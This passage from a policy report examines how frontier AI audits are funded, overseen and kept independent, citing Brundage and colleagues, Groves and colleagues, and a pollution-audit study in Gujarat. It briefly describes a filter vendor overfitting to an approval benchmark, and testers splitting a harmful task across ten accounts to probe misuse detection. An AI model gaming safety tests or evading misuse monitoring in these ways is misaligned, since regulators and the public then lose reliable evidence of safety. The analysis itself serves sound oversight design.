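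Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay the audit fees, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026. The levy could be small. If ten developers each needed a $1 million audit and had combined revenue of $10 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would cover the audits.

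Developers will still lobby whoever sets the fee to keep it low. If the fee doesn't cover the work, auditors will skip some of it, as they did in Gujarat. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the results, auditors can do the minimum and keep the money. The pool therefore also has to pay to repeat some tests.

#### An overseer of auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The new body could repeat a sample of audits with the same access as the original auditors, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

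Such a body would probably need a new law. It would also compete with auditors and developers for the same scarce experts, and the industry could come to dominate it. Brundage and colleagues suggest filling much of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries and funding it from several sources. Politics can also remove proposed safeguards from the law. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law that created the American audit oversight board left this out.

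Accreditation would help an overseer exclude incompetent auditors, but the people who do this work are cautious about how much it would achieve. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in checking AI systems, who broadly supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it. Some also felt that technical standards can narrow what an auditor looks at.

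#### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who don't work for the developer have the least reason to please it, but they may have to break a product's terms of use to test it properly. For example, to test whether a company notices one person spreading a harmful task across ten accounts, a tester has to open ten accounts. Asking for permission would spoil the test, because the company would know which accounts to watch. Auditors also face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, so they may turn down the riskiest systems.

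Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow accepted practice. It is difficult to decide how broad this protection should be. If it is too broad, careless testers who leak customers' data escape the consequences, and criminals claim to be researchers. Only researchers with lawyers will rely on it if it is too narrow. Legal protection also doesn't give testers access to a model's internals or the developer's unpublished tests.

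### The interests of auditors, insurers and regulators

Groves and colleagues call an assessment second-party if the assessor has a contract with the company it assesses, and third-party only if it has none. By that definition, much of what AI companies describe as third-party testing is second-party. Illinois's law forbids paying an auditor according to the result, but the developer still hires the auditor, who knows that a favorable report makes another contract more likely.

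Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There are barely that many leading AI developers, and auditors would have to compete for them. Auditors could also earn money from smaller AI companies or other work, though Brundage and colleagues warn against selling consulting to the companies they audit.

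Auditors and evaluators also have an interest in more auditing. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations could gain if regulators adopted its recommendations. A regulator should also get an estimate of how much auditing is enough from somebody else, though this interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

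Audits may be more reliable when insurers pay for them, because insurers lose money when an audit is wrong. That argument is weaker when the insurer also sells the standard, as AIUC does with AIUC-1. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which was written partly by two AIUC employees, says that payment by insurers or regulators merits particular attention, but it recommends no specific payment model. Suppose an insurer earns $40,000 for certifying a firm, and wrongly certifying a careless one adds $60,000 to expected claims. An insurer that pays all the claims loses $20,000 by certifying the careless firm. If it has passed half of the risk to another insurer, it pays only $30,000 in claims and gains $10,000. It also receives the fee this year, while the claims may take several years to arrive. Buyers therefore have reason to ask how much of the risk the certifying insurer keeps.

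Regulators mostly lack the staff to check the evidence developers supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent evaluation of leading AI systems, including those in government. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has much less. A regulator without enough experts has to accept the developer's summary, or a certificate from someone the developer paid.

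In Gujarat, unreliable audits and weak oversight reinforced each other. The regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and barely reviewed the audits because it thought them too unreliable to use. This gave auditors even less reason to be accurate. Companies sued to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports. They lost, though their complaint had some merit.

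### When approval or a discount depends on one test

A rule that rewards high scores gives companies a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way they can. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that people who have to meet a target will pursue the measurement and neglect what it was supposed to measure.

Suppose a regulator approves filters that score at least 95% on a named benchmark. One filter scores 90% on it and stops 80% of harmful answers in real use. Its seller has two options:

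| Option | Cost | Benchmark score | Harmful answers stopped in real use | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the filter on questions like those in the benchmark | $50,000 | 96% | 80% | Yes |
| Improve the filter generally | $500,000 | 93% | 85% | No |

The better filter costs ten times as much and fails the test. A seller that cares about its customers might choose it anyway, but it would lose the market to rivals that didn't. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect without commercial pressure, when their automated researchers' gains from training against a single benchmark did not carry over.

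An insurance discount works the same way. If the shop's insurer gives its 25% discount for a high score, the shop saves $48,750 a year by buying the filter trained on the benchmark. The shop's claims don't change, so the insurer gets nothing in return for the discount. The insurer could instead pay the discount at the end of the year to shops with few incidents, but shops would then have a reason not to report incidents.

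A better defence is to make training on the benchmark more expensive than improving the filter generally. The regulator could approve twenty benchmarks and choose one at random after the seller submits its filter. At the same price per benchmark, training on all twenty would cost $1 million, twice as much as the general improvement, and a filter that did well on all of them would probably be better anyway. But the regulator would need twenty decent benchmarks, and safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so a good filter could fail because of the draw. Drawing five benchmarks and averaging the scores would reduce the luck but require four more tests for every filter.
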